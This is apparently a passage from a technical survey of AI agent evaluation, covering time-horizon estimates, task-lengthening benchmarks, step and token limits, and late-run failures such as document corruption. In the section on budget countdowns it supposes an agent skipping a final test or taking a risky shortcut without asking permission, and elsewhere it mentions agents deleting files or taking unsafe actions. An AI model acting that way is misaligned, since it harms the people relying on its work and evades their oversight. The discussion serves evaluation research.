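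Changing the tasks also changed the results. The estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made progress look faster, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR had switched evaluation software at the same time, but three models it ran on the new suite with both systems got nearly the same horizons. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A time horizon always depends on the tasks used to measure it, and METR had no rigid rule for choosing these.

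ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much errors in the human times matter. METR averages only successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after six, the recorded length is four hours, which makes the task look shorter than it was for most people. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

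The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because an error that stretches all task lengths equally does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it, and ErnestScribbler mentions one that the available data cannot rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look too short compared with the rest.

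By the spring of 2026 the suite was running out of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build much longer ones. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, predicted that colleagues might struggle to write new software tasks that could still measure agents' true horizons at the end of the year.

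### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

METR changed the type of task as well as the length. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update on public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development. Its new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

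Agents kept improving at an exponential rate on tasks with a checkable answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal cites The Information for these figures, so the one-week figure deserves some caution. Still, a working week is around 40 hours, well beyond the task length at which the old suite stopped being reliable.

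Human times are still uncertain. If the human times for the new tasks have errors as large as those ErnestScribbler considered, a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

Results were very different on the tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

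Such results are hard to place on a scale of task length. When no model produces anything useful, the test shows that the task is too hard but not by how much. Length may also be the wrong scale. Scoring a philosophical argument presumably takes a person much less than a week, yet models that finish week-long software tasks fell short at it. If a suite ordered all of these tasks by how long they take a person, it would have failures at the short end and successes at the long end, and a curve fitted through them would describe neither group well.

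Nguyen and Fithian had already found, on the older suite, that multiplying a task's human time by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for an agent. They recommend publishing diagnostic plots beside any time horizon, especially as suites add longer tasks. The November results illustrate why, since an agent's horizon on tasks with checkable answers may be a poor guide to its performance on tasks without them.

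A program can check whether code works, but METR needed its own researchers to judge whether an evaluation was any good. Adding more tasks that need expert grading takes expert time for every attempt by every model, on top of the time needed to measure how long people take.

### Lengthening a task under control

Testers can avoid most of the cost of timing people by lengthening a short task. They know roughly how many steps each version requires and can produce as many versions as their budget allows. More importantly, the short and long versions involve the same kind of work, whereas METR's short and long tasks often involve different kinds.

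HORIZON, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, does this in two ways. For tasks on an operating system or a database, it inserts steps that even an ideal agent could not skip. A request for a list of customers might gain a condition that they ordered last month, then another that they have paid, and so on. If the base task requires *H\**(base) steps, the version at level *s* requires

*H\**(*s*) = *H\**(base) + Δ(*s*),

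where Δ grows with each level. On the operating system, each new level typically adds one or two permission checks. In the database, it may add two or three filtering operations.

For web and robot-control tasks, HORIZON instead joins separate tasks into one, so level 3 consists of three tasks. Wang and colleagues think this suits domains where the starting state varies and better represents work in which someone has to keep track of several goals.

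Inserting a step into a task can make everything after it depend on a correct result, while joining tasks leaves them independent unless one disturbs another, as when a robot knocks over a cylinder while stacking cubes. An agent could fail the first of six joined tasks and still complete the other five, so the scoring rule matters. If all six must succeed, the combined task is much harder than any one of them, even if the agent handles each as well as it would alone.

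The same level can also mean very different task lengths in different domains. If a database task and an operating-system task each required four steps at level 1, the database task would require 14 to 19 steps at level 6 and the operating-system task 9 to 14. Six web shopping tasks of eight steps each would require at least 48. A chart of success against level would make web agents look fragile by comparison simply because their tasks require more steps. Plotting success against required steps is fairer, but HORIZON lengthens tasks in one way for two domains and in another way for the other two, so a gap between a web curve and a database curve could still come from the domain or from the way the tasks were lengthened.

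Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 trajectories from versions of GPT-5 and from Claude models. Success fell as tasks got longer in all four domains, but the drop came at different lengths. Agents controlling a robot could break down abruptly on tasks with only a few sequential actions, while web agents could remain reliable over a similar number of steps. The researchers conclude that no single number of steps marks the point where agents fail. A claim that an agent "breaks down after ten steps" should therefore specify the kind of task.

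### Longer puzzles and harder steps

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed results from controlled lengthening. Its tasks resemble escape rooms. The agent receives a description of a room with unfamiliar tools and items, and can inspect an object or use a tool with particular values. Each tool runs a real function, such as decoding a text or doing arithmetic on very large numbers. Its output may be the input another tool needs, or may reveal something hidden. The agent succeeds only if it submits the correct final value.

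A program builds each puzzle backwards. It starts with a goal, works out which inputs the goal needs, finds or adds a tool or item that can supply each one, and repeats until the puzzle has the chosen size. It then runs the finished puzzle forwards to compute the answer. The difficulty level is the number of tools and items, from 5 to 25. This only approximates the number of steps, because the agent also has to inspect things. The puzzle can also branch, so the longest chain of dependent results may be shorter than 25.

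Guo and colleagues tested 16 models on 60 puzzles at each level up to 15. Eleven of the models also attempted 60 puzzles at level 20, and the three strongest attempted 30 at level 25. People attempted the same puzzles with the same interface and feedback. The table shows some of the success rates.

| | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 95% | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 83% | 80% | 71% | 60% |
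| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 83% | 70% | 53% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92% | 83% | 83% | 60% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 82% | 70% | 32% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 28% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

A suite that stopped at level 10 would have shown almost no difference between the four strongest models here. Claude Opus 4.6 was the weakest of the four at level 5 but did best at levels 20 and 25. Level 25 had only 30 puzzles, so its lead over GPT-5.4 there could be partly luck, but its lead over Gemini is too large for that. For Qwen3-8B, only level 5 is informative. It scored zero at both level 10 and level 15, so its results can't show whether level 15 is harder.

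The simple formula from the previous section assumes that each additional tool or item brings the same independent risk of failure, so the success rate at level 25 should equal the rate at level 5 raised to the fifth power. This predicts 59% for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 60%, but 65% for Gemini, which scored 13%. For Kimi at level 20, the formula predicts 81%, but the actual rate was 32%. People also did worse than predicted, scoring 80% rather than 92%.

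One reason is that a bigger puzzle also has harder steps. Some tools need only information that the agent can see at the start, so no earlier mistake can spoil their inputs. If longer puzzles were harder only because mistakes carry forward, agents should find these tools equally easy at every level. Guo and colleagues counted how many attempts the agents needed to use one correctly. At level 5 the efficient models needed fewer than two attempts, but at level 20 even the best needed 2.4 and the worst needed 6.5. They attribute the increase to the larger number of such tools and of values that might fit them. An agent in a room with 20 objects has more clues to confuse from the first step than it would in a room with 5.

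Lengthening a task can also change how hard its steps are. A new step brings new text, and possibly new tools or a kind of knowledge that the base task did not require. An added permission check, for example, tests whether the agent understands permissions as well as whether it can keep going for another step. If the added steps are trivial, the average step gets easier, and the agent may seem to cope with length better than it does. Testing the added steps separately in short runs is a partial safeguard, because an agent that fails at them there has a problem unrelated to length.

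Partial scores also help in interpreting results. At level 25, Gemini still resolved 74% of the tools and items on average but finished only 13% of the puzzles. It could still use tools, but a few unresolved pieces are enough to block the exit. Guo and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck is carrying intermediate results along a chain. Their runs had step limits, which can also cause failures in large puzzles.

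### Taking realistic jobs and recording their length

Escape rooms are deliberately unlike anything an agent would do at work. Other benchmarks, including Toolathlon and OSWorld 2.0, use jobs chosen for their realism, whatever their length. Toolathlon's jobs involve several software applications and take about 20 turns on average. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on operating a computer.

When a suite lets its tasks determine how long runs last, its results are easier to relate to actual use, but the tester only observes length and does not control it. An average of 20 turns could describe a suite in which every task takes about 20, or one that mixes many 5-turn tasks with a few 80-turn tasks. Only the second suite can provide any evidence of how success changes with length, and even there the 80-turn tasks may differ from the 5-turn tasks in kind as well as length.

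The recorded length also depends on which runs the tester counts. If only successful runs count, the hardest tasks have no recorded length because no agent completes them. Including failed runs adds the steps of agents that got stuck. Recording the steps in one good reference solution avoids both problems, but requires writing such a solution for every task.

A long run isn't necessarily demanding, either, because it may be closer to a series of short tasks than to one long task. Guo and colleagues point out that in many benchmarks the agent can choose each call from the latest result alone and rarely needs anything it learned much earlier.

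Companies can also measure agents on the tasks their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for AI research inside the company, grouping tasks by how long they would take a person. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

In these figures, the kind of work matters at least as much as length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The success rate was 46% in the shorter band and only 11 percentage points lower in the longer one. Under a constant error rate, doubling the length would have cut it from 46% to about 21%.

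But real work has its own selection problem, because researchers decide which jobs to give agents, and those jobs aren't fixed from month to month as they are in a benchmark. As researchers come to trust agents more, they will probably hand over harder jobs, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improve.

### Whether clean tasks overstate what agents can do

The company data have strengthened an older objection to METR's suite. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the suite's tasks are too contrived to show anything of substance about whether AI will replace human workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require the agent to economise on a limited resource,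 and very few penalise mistakes. He also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

METR accepts much of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real economically valuable work and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

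The lack of penalties for mistakes seems especially important for safety. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test environment can often restore it or work around the loss and still pass, but in a company's live system the same mistake may outweigh everything else the agent did in the run. A success rate on tasks without such penalties is therefore very little help in estimating the risk of leaving an agent alone for the same length of time.

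Witkin goes too far, though, in saying that we learn almost nothing from the benchmark. Unrealistic tasks can still show that one agent handles longer pieces of dependent work than another. But we can't convert results on those tasks into hours of real work, and the disagreement is now about that conversion.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. From the company data, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The projections are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October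 than the projections did.

The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. The projections come from a rule of thumb that converts a model's score on a general index of capabilities into a time horizon, not from measurements of these agents. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also acknowledges that people who know the work well may be up to ten times faster than those METR timed. If the companies' estimates assume an expert who knows the project, familiarity alone could account for most of the difference.

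The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. Agents at OpenAI succeed at nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon must be around two or three hours, about ten times the 80% figure. That ratio is as large as the one METR's standard fit gave for Claude Opus 4.6, where a few failures on very short tasks had pulled the 80% horizon down. Short jobs in a real company fail for many such reasons, including vague requests and broken tools. The 50% horizon is a few hours on OpenAI's research tasks and a working week on METR's tasks. That gap is well below a factor of 33 or 41, but it is still more than a factor of ten, so Naam's main point holds.

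Progress on real tasks does not look slow at every level of reliability. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. At a fixed success rate, the length of task they could complete therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam may be right that highly reliable work is improving more slowly, and many employers care most about that kind of improvement.

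Clean tasks can also understate what agents do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would naively suggest. Such jobs are unusually well specified, and an agent can check its progress at every stage. The same agent might well fail at a one-hour request from a colleague who hasn't decided what they want. Anyone using a benchmark to predict how an agent will do at a particular workplace needs at least a few tasks from that workplace for comparison.

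## Step limits and token budgets

Nearly every harness eventually stops a run, even if the agent hasn't finished. An agent that submits a wrong answer has failed, but one that the harness stops at step 100 might have succeeded at step 110, or might never have succeeded. Many scores count both cases as failures. Counting them together matters most for long tasks, which reach the limit most often, so success rates can fall with task length because of the budget rather than the agent.

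### The limits a harness can set

UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes six kinds of limit in the Inspect framework.

| Limit | What it counts | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (Inspect calls them turns) | Calls to the model | Calls that compact the context don't count |
| Messages | Everything in the conversation, including tool results | A step with several tool calls adds several messages |
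| Tokens | All tokens read and written, unless the tester chooses otherwise | Rereading the context uses up most of the limit |
| Clock time | Time from start to stop | One hanging command can use all of it |
| Working time | Clock time minus known waits | It can be too low, so a clock limit is needed as well |
| Cost | Tokens multiplied by their price | It needs price data for every model in the test |

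These limits are not interchangeable. The shop example from the first section has five steps but 12 messages: the request, five model outputs and six tool results. Token totals also grow faster than steps. With that example's token figures, a limit of 500,000 tokens allows about 29 steps, and doubling it to a million allows only about 42. Instead of all tokens, Inspect can count only the model's output, or a weighted mix such as all the output plus a tenth of the input, so the limit follows the agent's work more closely.

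When a run reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever exists at that point, rather than reporting an error. AISI says such runs are "nearly always" scored as incorrect, but the outcome depends on the scorer. With a limit of ten messages, the shop run would stop after the agent had fixed the code but before it had reported back. A scorer that runs the tests would pass it, while one that looks for a final report would fail it. Some harnesses give an agent that has used up its steps one last chance to answer, without tools.

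Limits on sub-agents can be harder to notice. If the main agent calls a sub-agent as a tool and the sub-agent reaches its own limit, Inspect sends the main agent a message about it and the run continues. The run can then end normally even though the harness cut off part of the work.

### What extra steps achieve

Raising a limit helps only if the agent was running out of steps. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 102 short research projects. In each project, the agent answers a chain of questions, usually four to six, by finding scientific papers and reading their figures and tables. It succeeds only if every answer is right. The agent could make up to 5, 10 or 15 tool calls per question. Success rose between 5 and 10 calls but hardly changed between 10 and 15.

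Running out of calls became much rarer when the limit rose from 5 to 10. At 10, the standard setting, it was one of several miscellaneous causes that together made up only about 3% of errors, so raising the limit to 15 could prevent few of the remaining errors. The test's design also limits the benefit of more calls. The final question usually allows no tool calls, because it tests whether the agent can use what it has already found, so a higher limit can help there only by improving the material the agent collects beforehand. GPT-5.2, the strongest model, answered 88% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59% of the final ones.

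The limit mattered far more in a test of web agents by Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*. Its 200 tasks involve several websites each, such as planning a trip or comparing products from different shops. A language model checks each run against a list of about six requirements, and a run is perfect if it meets all of them. With a limit of 100 steps, 44.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs were perfect. With 200 steps, 76.5% were, and 14.5% still hit the limit. (The paper gives the first count as 86 of 200, which would be 43%. Its results for easy, medium and hard tasks add up to 89, which matches 44.5%.)

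The 100-step limit had also exaggerated the effect of task length. Within that limit, Opus completed 98% of the easy tasks and 11% of the hard ones. On a set of 76 hard tasks, another 100 steps raised its success rate from about 10% to 64.5%, so much of the gap between easy and hard tasks came from the limit. The extra steps did not help a weaker model, Qwen-3.5-9B, which completed one of the same 76 tasks by step 100 and no others by step 200.

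The shape of the 100-step curve was a poor predictor of how Opus would perform with more steps. Jang and colleagues describe improvement as tapering past about 80 steps, which a tester could easily mistake for a ceiling. The share of Opus's runs that hit the limit, 39%, was a better sign that a longer limit might change the result.

One way to avoid this distortion is to give longer tasks more steps. In AgentEscapeBench, Guo and colleagues allowed 35 actions for the smallest escape-room puzzles and 80, 130, 160 and 200 for the larger sizes. For the first four sizes, the limit is about four to five times the minimum number of tool calls needed to solve an average puzzle.

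As the levels rose, the agents' calls grew faster than the minimum needed. Claude Opus 4.6 made about 1.5 times the minimum number of calls at level 5 and 2.8 times at level 20. GPT-5.4 went from 1.5 times to 5.8 times, averaging 214 calls at level 20. The limit at that level was 160 actions, so the units probably differ, since one action can apparently contain several calls. GPT-5.4 must still have been much closer to its limit than Claude was, and some of its failures at level 20 may be runs that the limit cut off. Guo and colleagues list the fixed budgets as a limitation because some models might benefit from larger ones.

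### Bounding the score without a limit

A tester can calculate how much a limit could have changed a score. Suppose that out of *N* runs, *f* finish by themselves and succeed, and *c* hit the limit. Counting every cut-off run as a failure gives the lowest success rate these runs could have had without a limit, and counting every one as a success gives the highest:

*f*/*N* ≤ success without a limit ≤ (*f* + *c*)/*N*.

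In the 200-step test of Opus, 153 runs were perfect and 29 hit the limit. Adding these gives 182, or 91%, but Jang and colleagues report an upper bound of 86%, or 172 runs. The difference implies that 10 of the 29 cut-off runs had already met every requirement when the harness stopped them.

| How the run ended | Perfect | Not perfect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped by itself | 143 | 28 |
| The run hit the limit | 10 | 19 |

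The success rate is 71.5% (143 runs) if all 29 cut-off runs count as failures, and 86% (172 runs) if they all count as successes. The lower figure is probably too strict for this benchmark, because further browsing would rarely undo a requirement that the agent had already met. Counting the 10 perfect cut-off runs as successes narrows the range to between 76.5% and 86%. Counting every cut-off run as a failure would be safer on a programming task, where an agent can break working code.

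In the 100-step test, 39% of Opus's runs reached the limit, so its score without a limit could have been anywhere from 44.5%, or slightly less, to about 83.5%. The test is therefore weak evidence of what Opus could do with more steps. For Qwen on the hard tasks, the 200-step range is much narrower, from 1.3% to 11.8%, which is enough to show that the limit was not its main problem.

These ranges cover only the effect of the limit, and chance variation adds roughly six percentage points either way to a score of 76.5% on 200 runs. Calculating the range separately for each length band also helps, because an average over all tasks can hide that most runs in a long band hit the limit.

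The same calculation works for unsafe actions. If 4 of 200 runs contain an unsafe action and another 29 hit the limit without one, the rate without a limit lies between 2% and 16.5%. A tester who reports only the 2% assumes that none of those 29 runs would have contained an unsafe action had they continued.

### A curve from one set of long runs

A tester doesn't have to repeat the test at every budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from UK AISI, derive the whole curve from runs with one large budget. For each successful run *i*, they record κ*ᵢ*, the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached a correct result. The success rate at a smaller budget *t* is then

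S(*t*) = (number of successful runs with κ*ᵢ* ≤ *t*) / *N*.

If 100 runs each have a budget of ten million tokens and 30 of them succeed within their first million, the success rate at one million tokens is 30%.

Each success has to be recorded at the time the work became correct, not when the agent stopped. Using the stopping time may have distorted Opus's curve on Odysseys. Its success rate was 44.5% at 100 steps, 50.5% at 120, 59.5% at 150, 67% at 180 and 76.5% at 200, so it rose fastest in the last 20 steps. If the curve places each success at the end of its run, the 10 perfect runs that hit the limit would all appear at step 200. They would account for 5 of the final 9.5 percentage points, and without them the rise over the last 20 steps would be no faster than before.

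The formula also can't show an agent ruining its own work, because a run that succeeds once still counts as a success afterward. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit many answers and counted the best one. In runs where agents received no feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. For an agent that will work unsupervised, a more realistic curve would score the state of the work at each budget and allow the score to fall.

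### What larger token budgets revealed

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five without. The harness compacted the context in long runs. The table compares scores at the largest budget with scores at the budget typical of published tests, or at the top of the typical range where budgets vary.

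| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

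Tokens still matter on software tasks, but the measured gains are small because the comparison starts from budgets that are already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget hundreds of times larger than usual made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

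Feedback also affects the gain from extra tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it was not. The smaller figure is more relevant to ordinary use, because users seldom know the answers to their questions.

To check whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget *B*, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = [S(*B*) − S(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

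which is the growth over the last doubling, expressed as points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below one point as weak growth. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, and all ten models in a separate set of 71 cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. But the threshold is low, since it corresponds to a rise of only 0.3 points between half the budget and all of it. With 12 FrontierMath problems and five runs of each, one late success adds 1.7 points and is enough to make the curve count as rising. A tester with a small suite should therefore look at how many late successes there were, as well as at the value of *g*.

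The evidence from cyber tasks is stronger. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests run with Irregular, an AI security company. UK AISI gave agents 50 million tokens per run, and they solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. UK AISI notes that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

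The token budget also changes measured time horizons. For the strongest models, UK AISI puts the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger figure is probably an extrapolation, because UK AISI has said the longest task in that suite is 12 hours. Among models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A small fixed budget can therefore understate progress between models.

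Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, UK AISI examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The tokens needed rose with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The data exclude tasks that no agent solved, so the longest tasks may need more tokens than this trend predicts. If every task has the same budget, the harness stops the longest ones first, and success appears to fall faster with task length than it would if every agent could finish.

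### Generous or fixed budgets

Large token budgets matter most in tests for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can use more tokens than the tester did. UK AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have appeared incapable of it. Even 100 million tokens may not be enough to show a model's full ability. When UK AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated networks, the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

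Even at 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid only about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from the number of runs. At $10 per run, attempting each of 71 tasks five times would cost $3,550 per model.

One way to save money is to choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets, where few runs succeed, and rises again at large ones, when most of the extra money goes to runs that are stuck. UK AISI suggests looking for the lowest point between the two. This suits an operator who wants value for money, but it can understate what an agent is able to do. Suppose that with a small budget, 100 runs cost $300 and produce 50 successes, or $6 per success. With a larger budget, they cost $600 and produce 58, or just over $10 per success. An operator using this method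 would choose the small budget and miss the eight additional successes.

A fixed budget makes sense when it matches how the agent will be used. A 100-step Odysseys run takes Opus about 30 minutes and costs about $2.50, and Jang and colleagues think people would not realistically wait that long. If an operator will stop the agent at 100 steps, the relevant success rate is 44.5%, however well the agent would do with 200.

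Fixed budgets also make comparisons easier, but the same number of steps does not always allow the same amount of work. On Odysseys, GPT-5.4 took about two actions per step and Opus always took one, so a 100-step limit allowed GPT-5.4 roughly twice as many actions. Token counts are not fully comparable between models either. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models across a wide range of matched budgets, which at least shows whether the ranking depends on the limit.

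UK AISI has had another reason for keeping a small limit. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, it caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and without that limit success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. Models can still be compared this way, but some failures come from the limit rather than the difficulty of the tasks, so the horizon partly measures how efficiently an agent uses tokens.

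A tester can often serve both purposes with one set of runs by using the largest affordable budget and reading the success rate at the operator's planned limit from the curve. This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit.

### Whether to tell the agent its budget

That condition fails if the agent knows how much of its budget remains. Inspect lets code read the remaining amount, so a harness can easily pass it to the agent. An agent that knows it has 100 steps may plan differently from one that knows it has 200. If it does, the first half of a 200-step run can't replace a 100-step test, and the tester needs separate runs at each limit.

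Odysseys provides indirect evidence that agents could use a count of their remaining steps. In one task about a birthday weekend in New York, Opus spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and looking through baseball fixtures. It used all 200 steps without writing the summary the user had asked for. In the 100-step test, half of Opus's 12 zero-scoring runs followed the same pattern. Jang and colleagues suggest that agents would benefit from planning with their remaining steps in mind. Their experiment doesn't show that a countdown would be enough, since an agent might see it and still keep searching.

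A countdown could also do harm. An agent that sees it is running out of steps might skip the final test run in the shop example, or take a risky shortcut instead of asking for permission. The test should therefore give the agent the same information about its budget as it will have in deployment. If the operator hasn't decided whether to show a countdown, the tester can run the same tasks at the same limit with and without one, and compare the success rate, the share of cut-off runs and the number of unsafe actions.

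## Failures of memory, accuracy and strategy in long runs

A large step budget removes one cause of failure on long tasks, but agents with plenty of steps left still have late failures, which are common in long runs and rare or absent in short ones. These failures have several causes, and a tester needs to know which one is responsible. Testers can estimate the rate of some late failures from many short runs, but others appear only in a long run or in a test that starts partway through one.

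### Three kinds of late failure

Suppose an agent has to copy 200 customer records from an old database to a new one, and record 160 comes out wrong.

An agent may fail more often in long runs simply because it has more chances to make a mistake, even if its error rate stays constant. For example, an agent that miscopies an average of one record in 200 will make at least one mistake in about 5% of ten-record runs and 63% of 200-record runs.

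The risk may also have grown by record 160, because the context then holds the details of 159 other customers and the agent may have started to mix them up. Its own earlier mistakes can make this worse through the self-conditioning described above.

Or the agent may have made the mistake much earlier. For example, in step 2 it may have set the new postcode column to hold numbers, which removes leading zeros. If customer 160 is the first with a postcode that starts with a zero, the error becomes visible only 158 steps later, even though the agent copied that record as carefully as the others.

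A tester can tell these apart by repeating record 160 many times from starting points that differ in either the context or the database. The table gives invented error rates for each case.

| Cause | Fresh context, correct database | Full context, correct database | Fresh context, the agent's own database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk taken more often | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Risk that grows with the context | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
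| Early error with a late effect | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% |

With 200 restarts from each starting point, an error rate of 0.5% produces about one error and a rate of 5% about ten, which is usually enough to distinguish the two rates. Each restart needs only a step or two, so the test takes little compute if the harness can save and restore the state of the database. The full context should contain no mistakes at first. Repeating the test with mistakes added then separates self-conditioning from the effect of length, as in the running-sum experiment.

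The experiments below don't run this whole comparison, but each changes some of these conditions and holds others fixed.

### Damage from repeated edits

People often ask a model to edit the same document repeatedly, and may not check it each time. Measuring the resulting damage would normally require a correct version of the document after every edit, which is expensive to produce for many kinds of work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by pairing each edit with another that reverses it. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, from accounting to crystallography and music notation.

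In one example, the document is a real accounting ledger. The model first splits it into separate files by type of expense, and then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. If *s* is the original document and *ŝₖ* is the document after *k* interactions, the score is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝₖ*),

where sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. Each round trip takes two interactions and starts from whatever the last one produced, but the comparison is always with the original. If the first round trip loses 6 of 100 ledger entries, the second starts with 94, and the missing 6 continue to count against the model.

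Ordinary measures of text similarity would penalise harmless changes, such as writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g, and could miss serious ones. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a program for each domain that extracts the content and compares it. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. A loss of 25% refers to this score, not to the share of words that have disappeared.

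The experiment covered 19 models over ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The models received documents of a few thousand tokens, along with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant material. On average, the three strongest models lost about 25% of the document, and the full set of 19 lost about 50%. The table shows five of the models. Its last column is a prediction that assumes each round trip preserves the same share of the document as the first.

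| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Predicted after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

Ranking all 19 models after 2 interactions and again after 20 gives nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. Laban and colleagues stress that a short test can mislead, but their example is an atypical pair, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, which were almost level after 2 interactions and 16 points apart after 20. The short test worked well for choosing between models, though it was a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

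The damage keeps accumulating over a long run, but not at an increasing rate. GPT-5.4 lost about 21 points over the first ten interactions and 8 over the next ten. In a longer test, its score was 58.7% after 100 interactions and still falling. The extra loss from longer documents follows a similar pattern. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. Laban and colleagues describe this as a snowballing effect, but the extra loss grew only about fivefold. It would have grown tenfold if every round trip had added as much as the first.

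More than 80% of the total loss comes from a few round trips with drops of at least 10 points each, and many of the others are almost perfect. GPT-5.4 had such a drop in 13.9% of first round trips. If that rate had stayed constant, 78% of its runs would have had at least one such drop by the end, but only 55% did.

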